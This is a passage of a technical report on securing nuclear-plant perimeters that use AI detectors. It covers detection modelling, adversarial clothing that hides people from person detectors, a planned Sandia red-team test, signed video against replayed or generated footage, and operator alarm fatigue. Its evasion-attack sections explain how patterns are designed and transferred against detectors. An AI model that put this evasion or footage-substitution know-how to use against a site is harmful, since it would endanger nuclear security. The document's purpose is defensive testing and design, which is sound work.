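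Without such data, analysts should treat all layers that run the same model as one layer, and count only the best-performing layer that detects an intruder early enough for a response. They can give more credit to two models from different vendors, but should not automatically treat them as fully independent, because both may have started from the same pretrained network or public images. Different software also helps little if neither camera can pick out people in fog.

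The case for full credit is strongest when the two sensors work on different physical principles and share no software, such as a camera and a buried cable. Even these may depend on the same power supply, network and alarm station operator. An operator who has learned to dismiss camera alarms may also dismiss the cable's alarms, a problem discussed in a later section.

### What the modelling tools can represent

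Plants increasingly do these calculations with software. The NRC report *Preliminary Assessment of Physical Protection Modeling and Simulation Tools* (Cohn, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes three government-owned programs developed at Sandia.

| Tool | What the analyst enters | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| PathTrace | Floor plans, delays, detection probabilities, one response time | Fastest, stealthiest and most vulnerable paths; probability of interruption |
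| Scribe3D | A 3D site model and experts' decisions during a tabletop exercise | A record of the exercise that staff can replay or change |
| Dante | A 3D site model, both sides' numbers, equipment and tactics | Results of many simulated attacks; probabilities of neutralisation and effectiveness |

NRC licensees have also used two commercial simulators, AVERT and Simajin, to support changes to their security plans.

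PathTrace divides the site into cells and gives each a delay and a fixed detection probability. In one example from Cohn and colleagues, a reinforced wall has a delay of 100 seconds and a detection probability of 50%, and a sensor zone has no delay and a probability of 90%. PathTrace can represent a learned camera only by a single detection probability, so the analyst has to build a separate model of the site for each kind of weather.

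Cohn and colleagues describe no setting that makes a miss in one cell raise the chance of a miss in another. An analyst can still model linked misses by running the model twice, once with the shared detector working and once with its detection probability set to zero in every cell that uses it. If the failure is random, the analyst can weight the two results by how often it occurs. If an adversary could predict or cause the failure, the second run is a separate scenario and needs no weighting.

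Dante's simulated attackers and guards react to each other, so detection can occur at different points in different runs. Byrum and colleagues prefer this kind of analysis for commercial plants and call for several hundred runs of each scenario. More runs reduce the random error in the result, but they cannot correct a wrong assumption. If the simulation treats two identical cameras as independent, more runs will only bring the result closer to the same mistaken 99%. By the formula used for crossings, 300 wins in 300 runs support an effectiveness of 99%, not 100%, and only if the model is accurate.

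Byrum and colleagues warn that a model representing a whole perimeter system as one line with one overall probability of detection cannot reveal a weakness in any particular sensor. This simplification is easy to make with fusion software because the software produces a single alarm. The analyst should enter separate probabilities for the system with all sensors working, with the radar off and with the camera off.

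Sensitivity analysis shows which figures most need testing. In another invented facility from Byrum and colleagues' report, the guards' shooting accuracy alone explained 51% of the variation in effectiveness, and shooting accuracy and perimeter detection together explained 73%. The other four variables together added only nine percentage points. At a site with a similar pattern, better tests of the perimeter sensor would be worth their cost.

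Cohn and colleagues also describe a real site where modelling changed the defences. In the model, intruders with false credentials had a high chance of getting through the staff entrance undetected, so the site added turnstiles and three-factor identification. The perimeter then became the weakest route, because guards in the towers could not react in time. Further modelling supported moving the guards closer to the target, and exercises confirmed that the results were credible. A site that installs a better camera should also rerun the whole assessment, since the weakest route may have changed.

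Byrum and colleagues recommend that NRC-licensed sites review their assessments at least every three years and analyse every proposed change to the facility, including temporary ones. A model update should count as a change. Otherwise a plant could update its detector several times while the assessment still contains the first version's score.

The NRC is preparing its staff to review more of this work. Its *Use of Physical Protection Modeling and Simulation (ModSim) Tools* says that operating plants already use modeling and simulation software and that the agency expects applicants for advanced reactors to rely on it more heavily. The NRC memo *Hypothetical Nuclear Reactor Facility Modeling & Simulation Data* (Araguas, 2025) introduces a worked example, for a fictitious small reactor, of how an applicant might document an evaluation.

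Nevius and Prescott (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Physical Security Using EMRALD and MAAP*, use a newer method that combines simulated attacks with the actions of plant operators and the behaviour of the plant, including the reactor. Sabotage of one system need not damage the reactor core if operators can respond in time. Idaho National Laboratory (2026), where this work is done, presents dynamic modelling as a way to find excess caution in existing security plans and reduce costs. Some of that caution may compensate for errors in the detection figures, so a plant should check which of its security layers rely on the same model before it uses such results to remove a guard post or a barrier.

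## Testing the detector against people who try to evade it

In an evasion attack, someone changes what the sensor records so that a trained model misclassifies it, for instance by wearing clothes with a printed pattern. Unlike a backdoor, this requires no access to the model's training. A detector can pass every ordinary test crossing and still be vulnerable, because the people in those tests do not try to fool its software.

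### Why a detector can miss a person in plain view

A detector adds up evidence from many small features of a picture. It uses features that tended to accompany the label "person" in training, which may not be the ones a human would use. Blotches that mean nothing to an operator can therefore greatly lower the detector's score for "person".

In the simplest kind of model,

change in score = w1 × d1 + w2 × d2 + … + wn × dn

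where each d is the change in one pixel and each w is the weight the model gives that pixel. Suppose 10,000 pixels change, and each moves the score by 0.0005 up or down. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.05. If they all push the same way, it moves by 5. Neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but they have a similar weakness.

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a standard detector on computer-generated pictures of people in patterned clothes. Its average precision, a score that reflects both misses and false detections, was 89% when the patterns were random and close to zero when the pattern was designed against that detector. Staged crossings by people in boldly patterned shirts would not have revealed this weakness.

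To design such a pattern, an attacker needs the model or a good substitute. With full access to the model, known as a white-box setting, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the score. In a black-box setting, the attacker must design the pattern on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) covers both settings. Its attacker knows everything about one person detector, and the pattern then has to work on detectors the attacker has never seen.

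### What the attack success rate counts

The usual measure is

attack success rate = test pictures in which the detector misses the person ÷ all test pictures of that person

Zhang and colleagues count a miss unless the detector draws a "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 that matches the person's true position closely enough. A perimeter system might raise an alarm on a badly placed box too, so its miss rate could be lower. Their miss rate also includes people the detector would have missed in ordinary clothes. Testers should therefore also film the same person on the same route in ordinary clothes and report both miss rates.

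The chance of crossing a zone without an alarm depends on the number of frames and the alarm rule, as well as the detection rate per frame. Suppose a pattern hides its wearer in 96% of frames, and the wearer is in view for ten seconds at ten frames a second. If the frames were independent, the camera would have a 98% chance of detecting the wearer at least once. If an alarm required three detections in a row, the chance of an alarm would be below 1%. A confirmation rule meant to suppress nuisance alarms can make an evasion attack much more effective.

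Frames in real video are not independent of one another, so testers need video of complete crossings. The review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) makes the same point about systems that track people over time. A tracker may recover someone the detector briefly lost, but an attack can also corrupt the track itself.

### From printed patterns to thermal clothing

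In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed that a printed pattern could hide the person carrying it from a detector of the kind used with surveillance cameras. A flat pattern works best when it faces the camera. *PBCAT* (2025) describes how other researchers then covered whole garments with patterns that worked from several angles, and later made the patterns look like ordinary camouflage.

Dela Cruz and colleagues describe how these attacks spread to other sensors. Wearable attacks on thermal person detectors appeared from 2021, and in 2023 researchers demonstrated a single patch that worked against visible-light and thermal cameras together. By 2026 there was clothing that targeted both kinds of camera and whose effect the wearer could switch on. The review shows that attacks on paired cameras are possible, but it gives no success rates for any of these attacks.

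The review also lists a 2024 method for hiding cars from thermal detectors. Horowitz notes that NRC rules require a physical vehicle barrier. A hidden car would still have to get past it, so hiding a car matters less at a reactor than hiding a person.

### Recent tests, mostly within ten metres

The clothing test by Zhang and colleagues is the most demanding recent test. They made one shirt and one pair of trousers, and filmed two people turning in circles about 4 metres from a camera. The clothes hid the wearers from an unprotected detector in 96% of frames. When the researchers added nine published defences to the detector, one at a time, the clothes' success rate was still between 65% and 98%.

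*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested more patterns and detectors, mainly by inserting 94 patterns into existing pictures. Without a defence, the average precision of 11 detectors ranged from 5% to 65%, with a mean of 31%. YOLOv7, a 2022 model and the newest YOLO model tested, did best. A vendor's current model may do better still, but a buyer would need test results to confirm it.

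They also photographed 30 printed patterns at 3, 6 and 9 metres. The detector's average precision rose from about 60% close to the camera to 85% at 9 metres, so the patterns lost much of their effect even over that short distance.

Two other studies report similar limits. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a pedestrian outdoors from an approaching car. A small detector reliably recognised the person holding blank paper, but missed the same person with a printed pattern for more than two seconds, though only once the car was within 4 metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 metres, based on 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle.

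### How far the results apply to a fence

A perimeter camera usually sees an intruder from much farther away. With the 640-pixel thermal camera and 30-degree lens described earlier, a mark 5 centimetres wide would cover about 15 pixels at 4 metres but less than one at 100 metres. At long range, clothing keeps more of its effect than a small patch because it covers more of the body. Zhang and colleagues found success rates above 20% against every defence at every distance they tested, but all those distances were far shorter than the length of a detection zone.

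Camera angle and light also affect the results. Zhang and colleagues' defences generally worked best when the wearer stood side-on to the camera, and Zheng and colleagues found that patterns were less effective in brighter light. According to Horowitz, one assessment method that the NRC accepts uses fixed cameras perpendicular to the intruder's expected path, which would tend to show the intruder from the side. But an intruder may change direction, and other cameras at the site may look along the fence.

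If a fence sensor raises the alarm and an operator checks the video, the operator will see a person in a printed pattern even if the detector does not. Evasion matters most where the model alone decides whether anyone looks. An adversary may also prefer simpler concealment, such as fog or cover, which requires no knowledge of the software. A site should therefore test its cameras on people crawling in bad weather before it spends money on tests with patterned clothing.

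One reason for concern is that clothes designed to evade one detector may also evade others. Zhang and colleagues designed their clothes against three versions of a detector, and the clothes also defeated the other seven. All ten were versions of the same detector, so this is limited evidence about unrelated products. However, vendors often build their products on the same few pretrained networks, so two brands may be more alike than they appear.

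Repeated attempts also improve an adversary's chance of evading the detector. If each pattern has a 5% chance of working against an unfamiliar model, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 patterns works is 64%. At the fence, failed attempts would bring out the guards long before the twentieth, but an adversary with a private copy of the same product could fail any number of times unnoticed. A site should therefore ask who else can buy or query its detector, and should not rely on the attacker having only one try.

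On balance, the studies show that a camera running a known model can fail badly at close range. Apparently, no published test of a working nuclear perimeter has shown either a successful evasion of this kind or reliable resistance to one. Since the design basis threat may include a well-prepared adversary, a site has good reason to run its own test.

### What each defence guarantees and costs

| Defence | What it guarantees | Main cost |
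|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Nothing; it improves resistance to attacks like those in training | Retraining, and possibly weaker detection of distant people |
| Filter that finds and erases patterns | Nothing; it works best on familiar patterns | Processing time, and a risk of erasing real people |
| Certified patch defence | Proof against patterns of a stated size and number | Many runs of the detector for each picture |
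| Sensor based on different physics | Nothing in general, but a pattern printed for a camera does not affect radar | Purchase, upkeep and its own nuisance alarms |
| Second trigger with fixed rules | An alarm whenever its signal passes a set level, whatever the model's output | More harmless alarms to assess |

In adversarial training, developers add pictures containing attacks, with correct labels, to the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that this cut the success rate of clothes designed to fool the ordinary detector from 96% to 5%. When they designed new clothes to fool the adversarially trained detector, the new clothes succeeded 77% of the time. The new clothes were an adaptive attack, meaning one that takes the defence into account, and a vendor's robustness figure means little unless the tests behind it included such attacks.

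The adversarially trained detector also did worse as the wearers moved away, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its difficulty with small objects. That would be a serious drawback at a fence. Its training had prepared it for faint changes across the whole picture, not for clothing, so the training against physical attacks that *PBCAT* proposes might work better.

Filters try to remove the pattern before the detector processes the picture. In Zheng and colleagues' digital tests, the three best filters raised mean average precision from 31% to about 76%. One of them took about 30 seconds per picture, far too long for live video. In the physical tests, the same filter sometimes erased people as if they were patterns, which at a fence would cause the detector to miss an intruder.

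How well a filter works also depends on which patterns its developers knew about. Natural-looking patterns got past the filters more easily, and adaptive attacks substantially weakened several filters. Retraining three filters on a wider collection raised average precision by about 15 percentage points, with gains even on two kinds of pattern that were not in the training data. A buyer should ask which patterns the vendor kept out of training and used only for testing.

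A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that, within stated limits, a pattern cannot hide a person from the detector. One approach runs the detector on many copies of a picture, each with a different part covered. If the pattern is small enough, at least one copy covers it completely, and the person will be detected as long as the detector can still recognise them in that copy. The proof does not extend to clothing that covers most of the body, because covering the pattern would also cover the person.

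The number of copies grows quickly with the number of patterns the defence must allow for. In an invented example, 60 copies at 20 milliseconds each take 1.2 seconds. Allowing for two separate patterns could require 60 × 60 copies, which would take 72 seconds. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences against a single patch. The defences' proofs were narrow in scope, and their average precision was between 68% and 72%, compared with 86% to 87% for the best filters.

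For a perimeter, a sensor based on different physics is usually the better purchase, if the alarm rule makes use of it. Suppose an attack cuts a camera's probability of sensing an intruder from 95% to 35%, while a radar still senses 90% of intruders and the two sensors miss independently. The site then senses 93.5% of these intruders if either sensor can raise the alarm, but only 31.5% if both must respond. Fusion software that combines evidence more flexibly falls between these figures, so testers need to attack the complete system with its real settings.

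Pairing a visible-light camera with a thermal one offers less protection than pairing it with radar, because researchers have already attacked both kinds of camera with one garment. The two cameras can still help reveal an attack, and Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between them, or a sudden break in a track, as a warning sign.

The second trigger can be a microwave line wired straight to the alarm station, or a simple rule on the existing camera. The rule could send the operator a separate, lower-priority alarm when the camera picks up a person-sized patch of moving pixels that the classifier does not label "person". Deer would also cause some of these alarms, so a site should measure the extra workload before adopting the rule. Unlike the microwave line, the rule also shares the camera's weaknesses in fog and darkness.

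### Sandia's adversarial test of Deliberate Motion Analytics

The closest public example of such a test in the nuclear field is the vulnerability assessment of Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), Sandia's fusion software, which the NRC requested in July 2024. Russell's September 2025 plan describes how people would try to cross a DMA detection zone without triggering an alarm.

The plan starts with safety, environmental and classification reviews, followed by preparation of the test ground. Sandia would mow the vegetation to a height of 8 to 15 centimetres but would not level the ground or cover it with gravel, which sites usually do between two fences. It would then run baseline crossings and record nuisance alarms to confirm that everything worked before anyone tried to defeat it. Without that step, testers could mistake a badly aligned sensor for a successful attack.

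An internal team of Sandia security specialists and DMA's developers would be the first to test the detector. They would learn how each sensor and the algorithm work, propose ways to get past them, try these in the field and record the results on video. They would then repeat the process with new ideas. Giving the attackers full information is sound, because if they had to guess, the test would partly measure how well the developers keep secrets.

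Developers know where to look for flaws but have an interest in finding few, so the plan adds a round of testing by outsiders, lasting about a month. It lists NRC security specialists as essential and would also invite the Department of Energy's Composite Adversary Team, a Defense Department team and staff from other national laboratories. If travel budgets ran short, outsiders could suggest attacks by video conference for the DMA team to carry out. This would be a weaker test because the outsiders could not adjust their approach on site after an attempt that nearly succeeded.

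When an attack succeeds, the plan requires testers to determine whether a sensor or the algorithm was at fault, to learn what needs repair. An attack may also defeat one sensor while sensor fusion still detects the intruder. A site should log these hidden failures because they show which attack would work if the other sensor were out of service.

The plan requires a site to repeat the baseline tests after a software change. The site should also repeat the successful attack and try variations on it, as an adversary would. If the detector senses ten out of ten attempts after a repair, the site can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of sensing that attack is at least 74%.

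An adversarial test as a whole does not produce a probability in this way, because the testers choose their attacks rather than drawing them at random. If they find no way through, that shows only that these testers failed with the time and information they had. The test report should therefore state how many approaches they tried, how long they had and which software version they tested.

Sandia limited the assessment to physical attempts by intruders on the ground, leaving out drones, swimmers and cyber attacks. The assessment is mainly a test of sensor fusion, so a plant that uses a camera classifier on its own would need to test that classifier separately, comparing patterned clothing with plain clothing.

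Russell's slides from April 2026 gave June 2026 as the completion date. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public statement that Sandia has finished the assessment and no public summary of its findings. This is weak evidence about the outcome, since the plan called for a restricted report from the start. A prospective buyer should ask Sandia and the NRC whether the tests took place, whether NRC specialists attended and whether any weaknesses remain unresolved.

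### How much to publish

The plan calls for a report marked as controlled unclassified information, which only approved readers may see, and possibly a secret appendix on any vulnerabilities. These restrictions are justified because a description of a working attack would help an adversary at every site with the same software, and a fix may take months to reach them all.

Less obvious details can also help an attacker. Eggers and Sample warn that adversaries can assemble facility layouts, hardware models and software versions from company websites, conference papers and public records, and that AI tools make the search faster. They describe a small photo on a corporate website that, when enlarged, showed the models and status of control equipment. An attacker could likewise learn which product to practise on from a vendor's announcement that a named plant has bought a certain detector.

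However, secrecy also protects weak products from criticism. Many of the defences that Zhang and colleagues defeated had looked effective in their developers' own tests. Zheng and colleagues found that earlier studies had used different attacks, settings and measures, so the results were hard to compare. Outsiders could discover these problems because the methods were public, and the shared collection of patterns then helped improve several defences. If only a developer and its sponsor see a nuclear product's test results, nobody else can correct mistakes in them.

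Secrecy is also likely to weaken over time, because vendors sell the same model to many customers, staff change jobs, and insiders may know the settings. A site should therefore choose defences that still work when the attacker knows the design, such as an independent sensor, and treat secrecy as a way to gain time for repairs.

Sandia's procedure offers a way to publish part of the results. In the field, the testers would record only "Test 1", "Test 2" and so on, with "detected" or "not detected" beside each. According to Russell, this tally would not be classified, but adding what each test involved might make it so. A public summary could therefore give the number of approaches tried, the number that succeeded before and after repairs, the software version and the organisations that took part.

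An adversary could learn from even a bare count whether there are weaknesses to find, so Sandia should publish the count only after the repairs. Cleared specialists who did not work on DMA should review the full report, and cleared staff at each plant that buys the software should be able to read about the weaknesses that affect their plant. Otherwise, a plant could install DMA without knowing which weaknesses its guards or other sensors have to cover.

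## Keeping recorded or generated footage out of the video feed

False footage, such as a recording of an empty fence, hides an intruder from both the detection software and the operator when it replaces the live picture. Patterned clothing may hide an intruder from the software, but an operator who looks at the picture will still see a person.

Suppose an intruder sets off a separate fence sensor at the earlier example site while the screen shows a recording. The operator sees undisturbed ground, as in a false alarm. If operators dismiss 19 out of 20 such alarms, detection falls from 85.5% to less than 5%. If the camera's own analytics are the only sensor, there is no alarm. A better detector would not help, because it would never receive a picture of the intruder.

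### From the lens to the operator's screen

*Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, a 2014 Sandia paper by Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, defines authentication as confirming that a picture comes from the expected source, at the expected time, and that nobody has modified it. Each link between the scene and the screen needs its own protection.

| Link | What could make the picture false | Main protection |
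|---|---|---|
| Scene in front of the lens | A photograph or screen in the camera's view | Cameras that watch each other; unpredictable light |
| Image sensor and encoder | Altered electronics | Sealed housing with a tamper alarm; signing beside the sensor |
| Cables and network switches | Another source in place of the camera | Signatures; line supervision; a separate network |
| Video server and recorder | Old or edited recordings | Signatures with a trusted time; few people with access |
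| Analytics and operator's display | Video that nobody has verified | Signature checks at both points |

Line supervision continuously monitors a connection and raises an alarm if it breaks or its properties change. It can show which cable someone has disturbed, but not whether the pictures are genuine. An isolated video network gives outsiders fewer ways in but offers much less protection against an insider.

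The last two links are easy to neglect. Many video servers shrink or recompress pictures, so the camera's signature no longer matches. To avoid this, the site can send the original stream to the analytics and the display. Otherwise the server has to check the signatures before it converts the pictures, and it needs as much protection as the cameras.

### What generation adds to replay

Replayed footage is real video recorded earlier, so an alert operator has some chance of noticing that it does not match current conditions. It may show dry ground during rain, shadows on the wrong side of a post, or no sign of a patrol that has just reported from the fence.

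AI-generated footage can remove those mismatches by matching the current weather, the time of day and the usual activity. It can also show a plausible harmless cause for an alarm. Case Lackner and Zarka warn that widely available AI models help even fairly unsophisticated adversaries to manipulate data streams. But generating footage does not give them access to the video network, the camera's signing key or the other sensors on the fence. The false data still have to enter the system somewhere, as in the injection attacks on identity checks described earlier, and a site can best stop them at that point.

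There seems to be no public case of false footage in the surveillance feed of a nuclear site, and well-documented cases at other kinds of site are hard to find. Baldwin and colleagues take their example of replay from the film *Ocean's Eleven*. The closest known case at a nuclear site involved instrument readings. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while replaying recorded readings of normal operation.

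Security Today's *Hackers Reverse Engineer Stolen Flock Surveillance Camera Data* (2026) reports that a hacker group removed a Flock Safety camera, which reads number plates, and extracted the data stored inside. The group exposed pictures and did not falsify any, but the same method could expose a signing key in a poorly protected camera. The lack of public cases of footage substitution is weak evidence that the threat is small, because sites keep incidents secret and a successful substitution might go unnoticed.

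### How a camera signs its video

A camera can sign its video with a private key that never leaves a protected chip. Software elsewhere checks the signature with the matching public key. *Signed video*, from the camera maker Axis, describes a feature of this kind that ties each signature to the identity of one camera.

ONVIF, an industry body whose standards let equipment from different makers work together, is turning the method into a common standard. Under ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026), the camera calculates a hash for each compressed frame, a short code that changes if the data change. Compressed video consists of groups that start with one complete frame, followed by frames that record mainly what has changed. The camera therefore ties each later frame to the complete one:

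code for a frame = H(H(complete frame), H(this frame))

where H is the hash function. At the end of a group, the camera lists these codes, adds the code of the previous group's first frame, and signs the list. Editing a frame changes its code, and removing or reordering a group breaks the connection to the one before.

The signature arrives only after the group of frames is complete. At 10 frames a second and 20 frames per group, the first frame cannot be checked for two seconds, about as long as a runner takes to cross the cleared ground. Operators should therefore see every frame immediately, with a clear warning on any that later fail the check. The specification also lets cameras sign part of a group, which shortens the wait.

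ONVIF acknowledges that removing the signatures turns signed video into ordinary video without any visible change, because video players ignore the part of the stream that holds them. The alarm station's software must therefore treat a missing signature as a fault to investigate. If it only stops showing a "verified" symbol, the operator may not notice.

Lost data will also make some signature checks fail. Twenty cameras that each sign once a second produce about 1.7 million signatures a day, so if one in a million arrives damaged, operators get about two warnings a day. Cameras can send each signature more than once to reduce this number. A site could also raise an alarm only after several failures in a row, but false footage could then run for longer.

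According to ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on* Q&A page, the standard is still a release candidate, and the final version is expected at the end of 2026. A plant that buys cameras that sign their video before then should ask whether the maker will update them to the final version.

### Proving that the picture is live

Signing video with the camera's key stops generated footage, whose maker lacks the key, but does not by itself stop a replay of the camera's own recordings, because old signatures remain valid. The signed data must also include the time, from a clock that an intruder cannot set. Baldwin and colleagues point out that a clock hanging in the camera's view proves little, because its owner can set it to any time.

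A stronger method is for the alarm station to send each camera a new random number every few seconds, which the camera includes in its next signature. An earlier recording cannot include this number because it had not been chosen when the recording was made. The station should also keep a list of which signing key belongs to which camera position. Otherwise, live and correctly signed video from one stretch of fence could be displayed as video from another.

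Even perfect signing protects footage only from the image sensor onward, so if someone puts a photograph in front of the lens, the camera will sign the image of it. Baldwin and colleagues suggest placing cameras so that each is in another's view. They also built a laboratory model that shines coloured spots of light into the scene in an unpredictable order, so that software can check whether each spot appears in the picture. The model used lamps of four colours and a safeguards camera about 2 metres behind its front optics. The blue spot was clearly visible on a toolbox in a brightly lit room.

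If the lamp can show four colours in four positions, there are 16 combinations. Footage prepared in advance has a 1 in 16 chance of matching one random choice, and about a one in a million chance of matching five in a row. A system that altered live pictures could in principle add the right spot of light, so the check should also require the spot to appear within a fraction of a second.

The laboratory model is not ready for use on a real perimeter. Baldwin and colleagues had not yet automated the check, and a small lamp may not be visible 100 metres away in sunlight. For a similar effect, a site could switch its floodlights or infrared lamps at random moments during the night, or turn a movable camera by small random amounts. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* uses depth to confirm that a camera photographed a real object and not a flat screen. As of December 2026 it works only for still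 images, but a perimeter lidar could provide a comparable check.

### Comparing the picture with other sensors

A microwave or buried-cable sensor with its own connection to the alarm station does not depend on the video network. Routine guard patrols can test both the sensor and the video. When guards walk through a zone, the sensor should respond and the guards should appear on screen. If the sensor responds but the screen shows nobody, the video may be false, or the camera may be showing the wrong zone. Patrol times have to vary, because otherwise recorded or generated footage could show a patrol at the expected time.

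Deciding what to do is harder when a fence sensor raises an alarm and the picture shows nothing. Sending a guard every time is the safest rule, but it takes time. If each of 20 zones just meets the NRC's goal of one false alarm a day, guards would make 20 trips, which at ten minutes each would take more than three hours a day. A site that cannot spare this time could send a guard whenever two unrelated sensors agree or the video fails a signature check, and spot-check a random share of the other alarms.

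Fusion software can undermine this defence if it treats an empty picture as evidence that no intruder is present, because false footage may then cancel a correct radar alarm. A buyer should ask how the software handles video that fails verification. The safest setting ignores that video and lets the remaining sensors raise the alarm.

### The inspectors' cameras as a precedent

International nuclear inspectors have had to solve this problem because they leave their cameras in other people's buildings. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, which help it check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The operator of each building has daily access to the area around the camera, while the inspectors may be away for months. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), a chapter on these techniques, gives the example of a three-month absence. It therefore requires that inspectors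 be able to recognise falsified data, and infers that the equipment must also reveal tampering.

The IAEA's current camera has a secure core around its optical sensor and a housing designed to show evidence of tampering. Three layers of cryptography protect its data, and its batteries let it run for long periods without outside power. The conference summary *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014) adds that independent third parties made assessments during procurement.

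These cameras show that signing at the sensor can work for years inside nuclear facilities, against an adversary with far better access than most intruders have, but not that it works quickly enough for an alarm station. An inspector can discover a broken seal or a bad signature weeks later and still draw the right conclusion, but a site operator has only seconds. Baldwin and colleagues also describe cameras that meet safeguards requirements as typically expensive, so a plant could reserve the most heavily protected models for the zones where video is the only means of assessment.

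### Why detecting fakes is a weaker defence

Software that checks video for traces of AI generation is attractive for existing plants because it needs no new cameras. But no one seems to have published a test of such software on live perimeter video. Tests on faces or social media clips would be a poor guide to its performance on grainy thermal images of an empty fence, which contain hardly any detail that could reveal a fake.

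Its error rate would also have to be extremely low. If the software checks every ten-second clip from 20 cameras, it makes 172,800 checks a day. Wrongly flagging one clip in a thousand would produce about 173 alarms a day, in addition to those from the fence. A detector of generated images is also unlikely to catch replayed footage, because that footage is real video.

A signature check works however realistic the false footage is, as long as the key stays secret and the signature scheme remains unbroken. A site may have to retrain or replace its detector as generators improve, but a detector could still be useful for examining unsigned recordings after an incident.

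### Cameras that may outlast their cryptography

The cryptography that cameras use to sign footage may be weaker than previously thought. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so a plant cannot tell from the statement whether its cameras' signatures are affected. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

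If someone could forge a camera's signature, false footage would pass every check described above except those that rely on the scene or on other sensors. For live video, the signature only has to be secure at the moment of the alarm. Recordings that may serve as evidence need protection for years, so a site should sign its archive again with a newer scheme while it can still trust the old one.

The camera's firmware is a more serious concern. A camera uses a key fixed in its hardware to check that updates come from the maker, so anyone who could forge the maker's signature could install firmware that signs false pictures with the camera's real key. The US National Security Agency warned in a notice of 2 December (NSA (2026)) that such keys and their algorithms may be hard to update during a device's life, and that a poor choice at purchase could mean replacing the hardware.

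Surveillance cameras stay in service long enough for quantum-resistant encryption to matter. Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016), in *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, date the technology in the IAEA's cameras to about 2007. They expected the agency to need a successor from 2025 that would run for at least ten years. A camera that a plant installs in 2027 could still be working in 2037. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that US federal agencies must finish moving to such encryption by 2030, and that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. A commercial reactor may not fall under either rule, but its operator can write the same requirement into its contracts.

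The new signature schemes may themselves need replacing. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate scheme not yet in use. In November the company published separate results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA, one of NIST's new signature standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, judges the lattice attack far beyond practical reach and recommends continuing the move to the new schemes. It advises choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, says ML-DSA users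 don't need to act now but should prepare for a change of algorithm or key size.

Larger signatures should not overload the video network. At its highest security level, ML-DSA produces 4,627-byte signatures, compared with 64 bytes for a common older scheme. Sending one signature every second adds about 37 kilobits per second, less than 1% of a 4-megabit-per-second video stream. The signing chip is more likely to be the limit, so the NSA wants buyers to insist on spare processing power and memory.

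A plant can start by listing the signing algorithms used for each camera's video and firmware, and whether the maker can change them. Under ONVIF's specification, the signing algorithm depends on the camera, so two models that meet the standard may use different ones. Cameras with an older algorithm that cannot be changed should be replaced first. Until they are, the plant has to rely more on line supervision, the separate network, and fence sensors that are not on that network.

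## Keeping alarm station operators critical of the machine

Even with a good detector and genuine pictures, a person in the central alarm station usually makes the final judgement. A filter that removes harmless alarms should make that judgement easier, but it also introduces new errors because the operator now supervises a machine that examines most alarms instead of examining every alarm personally.

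### The operator's task with and without a filter

Staff at Sandia interviewed people who had worked as alarm station operators. *Human Factors in Security*, by Speed, Woo and colleagues, lists 12 critical decisions an operator makes and 63 pieces of information needed to make them. One of the hardest decisions is whether an alarm is real. The operators asked to see each alarm's location and sensor type, mainly to work out whether the alarms formed a path toward the site's most important target. A map that also showed each alarm's age would make such a path easier to see.

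The console in the study made the operators' job harder. The site's procedure required them to acknowledge every alarm and pick its cause from a series of menus. When several alarms arrived close together, even the console's developer was soon overwhelmed.

Alarms also have to wait their turn. Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization*, model the alarm station as a queue. With one operator who takes about 45 seconds per alarm, their formula gives

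average wait ≈ 0.5 × 45 seconds × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the operator is busy. At 40 alarms an hour, u is 0.5 and the average wait is 23 seconds. At 60 an hour it is 68 seconds, and at 72 an hour nearly three and a half minutes. Even the shortest of these waits would use up the 17-second margin at the building door in the earlier vulnerability assessment. The 45 seconds is an assumed figure, so a site should time its own operators.

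A perimeter that averages 40 alarms a day usually has almost no queue, but a storm could produce 40 in an hour. A filter that removes 95% of harmless alarms would leave the operator with about two of those 40.

### Ignoring real alarms after many harmless ones

People who receive many harmless alarms start to respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The best evidence comes from airport staff who check X-ray images of bags using software that draws a red frame around possible explosives. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners. When only 30% of the alarms were genuine, the screeners ignored about half of the genuine alarms on difficult targets.

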